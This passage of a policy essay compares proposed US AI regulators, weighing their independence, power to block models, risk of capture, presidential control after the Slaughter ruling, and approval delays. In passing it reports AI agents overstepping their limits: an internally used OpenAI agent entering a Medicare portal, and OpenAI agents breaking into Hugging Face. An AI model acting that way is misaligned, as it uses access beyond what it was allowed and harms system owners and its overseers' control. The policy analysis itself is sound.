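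| Proposal | Independence | Power to block a model | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Part of Commerce | Yes | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Part of Commerce | Yes, through approval before release | Closest to an NRC license |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Part of Commerce | Yes, and it could limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies |
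| Rasser's agency | New agency with safeguards against capture | Emergency remedies matched to the risk | Mutual recognition with allies |

The Commerce Department is a questionable place for an independent regulator. It promotes exports of American AI, and its secretary issued the June order against Anthropic. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar combination of roles, since it both promoted and licensed reactors. A separate agency would have its own budget and no exports to promote, although since *Slaughter* the president could dismiss its head as easily as he can dismiss the Commerce Secretary.

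A regulator's power to block a model means little unless it is clear what triggers it. The FRONTIER Act would let a regulator stop a model even though no binding federal standard specified what the developer had to avoid, which would leave companies nearly as uncertain as they were in June. The MONITOR Act would give them a clearer procedure. But approval before release would not by itself have covered the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because OpenAI was using it internally.

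The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to covering that case. Evaluators inside a company could examine unreleased models, and developers would be liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties. An Australian agency might still have trouble suing in an American court. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and it had one Republican backer. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to Trahan's bill after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Such rules would help cover internal use.

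A regulator's access to secrets depends mostly on what other agencies must share with it. A Commerce regulator could not fully use its power to block without seeing the NSA's classified test results. Rasser's agency would have the same difficulty, even with security as its main purpose, unless its statute required other agencies to share information, as section 205(e) does.

Military use is the hardest of the four points for any civilian regulator. A Commerce official who blocks the sale of a model does not stop the Pentagon from running a copy it already has. If the final law broadly exempts national-security systems, as the EU AI Act does, companies could put a blocked model on a classified network and no outsider would examine it. If the law has no exemption, a civilian official could delay a weapon during a war. A clause like section 202, limited to models that the government shares with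 the public, would largely avoid both problems.

### Capture, politics and delay

Industry could capture an AI regulator more easily than most. Companies have the experts, the computers and much of the evidence, and can offer an official a far better salary. Rasser replies that the existing system is already captured, since one company's unvalidated claim led to the June shutdown. This is a good argument for an agency with a procedure, but it doesn't show that the agency would stay independent. The agency could reduce the risk of capture by requiring staff to wait before joining a developer, publishing the reasons for its decisions, and having a second team repeat the important tests.

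According to the ABA Journal, Republicans welcomed the *Slaughter* ruling because it makes agencies answer to an elected president, while Democrats and some former officials feared it would politicize nuclear safety, among other things. The Supreme Court's majority argued that agencies the president doesn't control often take direction from Congress instead. In a passage of her dissent that Ms. Magazine (2026) quotes, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed nuclear energy first among the functions that Congress and presidents had chosen to keep at a distance from partisan politics.

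Even Justice Neil Gorsuch, who was in the majority, saw how a president's appointees could abuse this control. He recalled that the head of the broadcasting regulator had objected to a television host's remarks and then warned companies of "additional work" ahead. An AI regulator could make the same threat to a company whose chatbot annoyed the president. To prevent such abuse, Gorsuch wants courts to enforce stricter limits on the powers Congress gives the executive.

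That favors fixed duties over broad discretion. Rasser wants an agency "more insulated" from political pressure than the present system, and after *Slaughter* the insulation has to come mostly from procedure. A president can dismiss an administrator who refuses to suppress a report. But if the statute requires publication within 15 days and lets outsiders sue, the next administrator will have the same duty, and a judge can enforce it. The December bills and any successors should specify who may sue, because Executive Order 14409 shows how easily a drafter can leave outsiders without that right.

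Delay may be the most practical objection to requiring approval before release. Mark and Scher, who favor such approval, consider the ordinary procedures for writing federal rules too slow for AI. Even the shortened limit of 18 months for a decision on a new reactor would be far too long for a model. Mythos Preview's seven-month lead in hacking would have disappeared long before the regulator reached a decision. A company waiting for approval could also fall behind foreign developers who don't need it.

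A regulator can work faster if it tests models during training and has a fixed deadline. The administration's framework allows 30 days, so officials apparently believe they can learn something useful in a month. Some dangers will take longer to find, so the regulator could allow a limited release and keep the power to narrow it, which is roughly how an operating license works.

Reporting duties avoid most of this problem, because a company can keep selling its model while it files a report. But these duties can still start late. Congress left the NRC to define a "substantial safety hazard," and the NRC did not issue that rule until June 1977, more than two years after it opened. An AI statute could include the first definition, beginning with an agent that enters a computer system without the system owner's permission, and let the regulator add others later.
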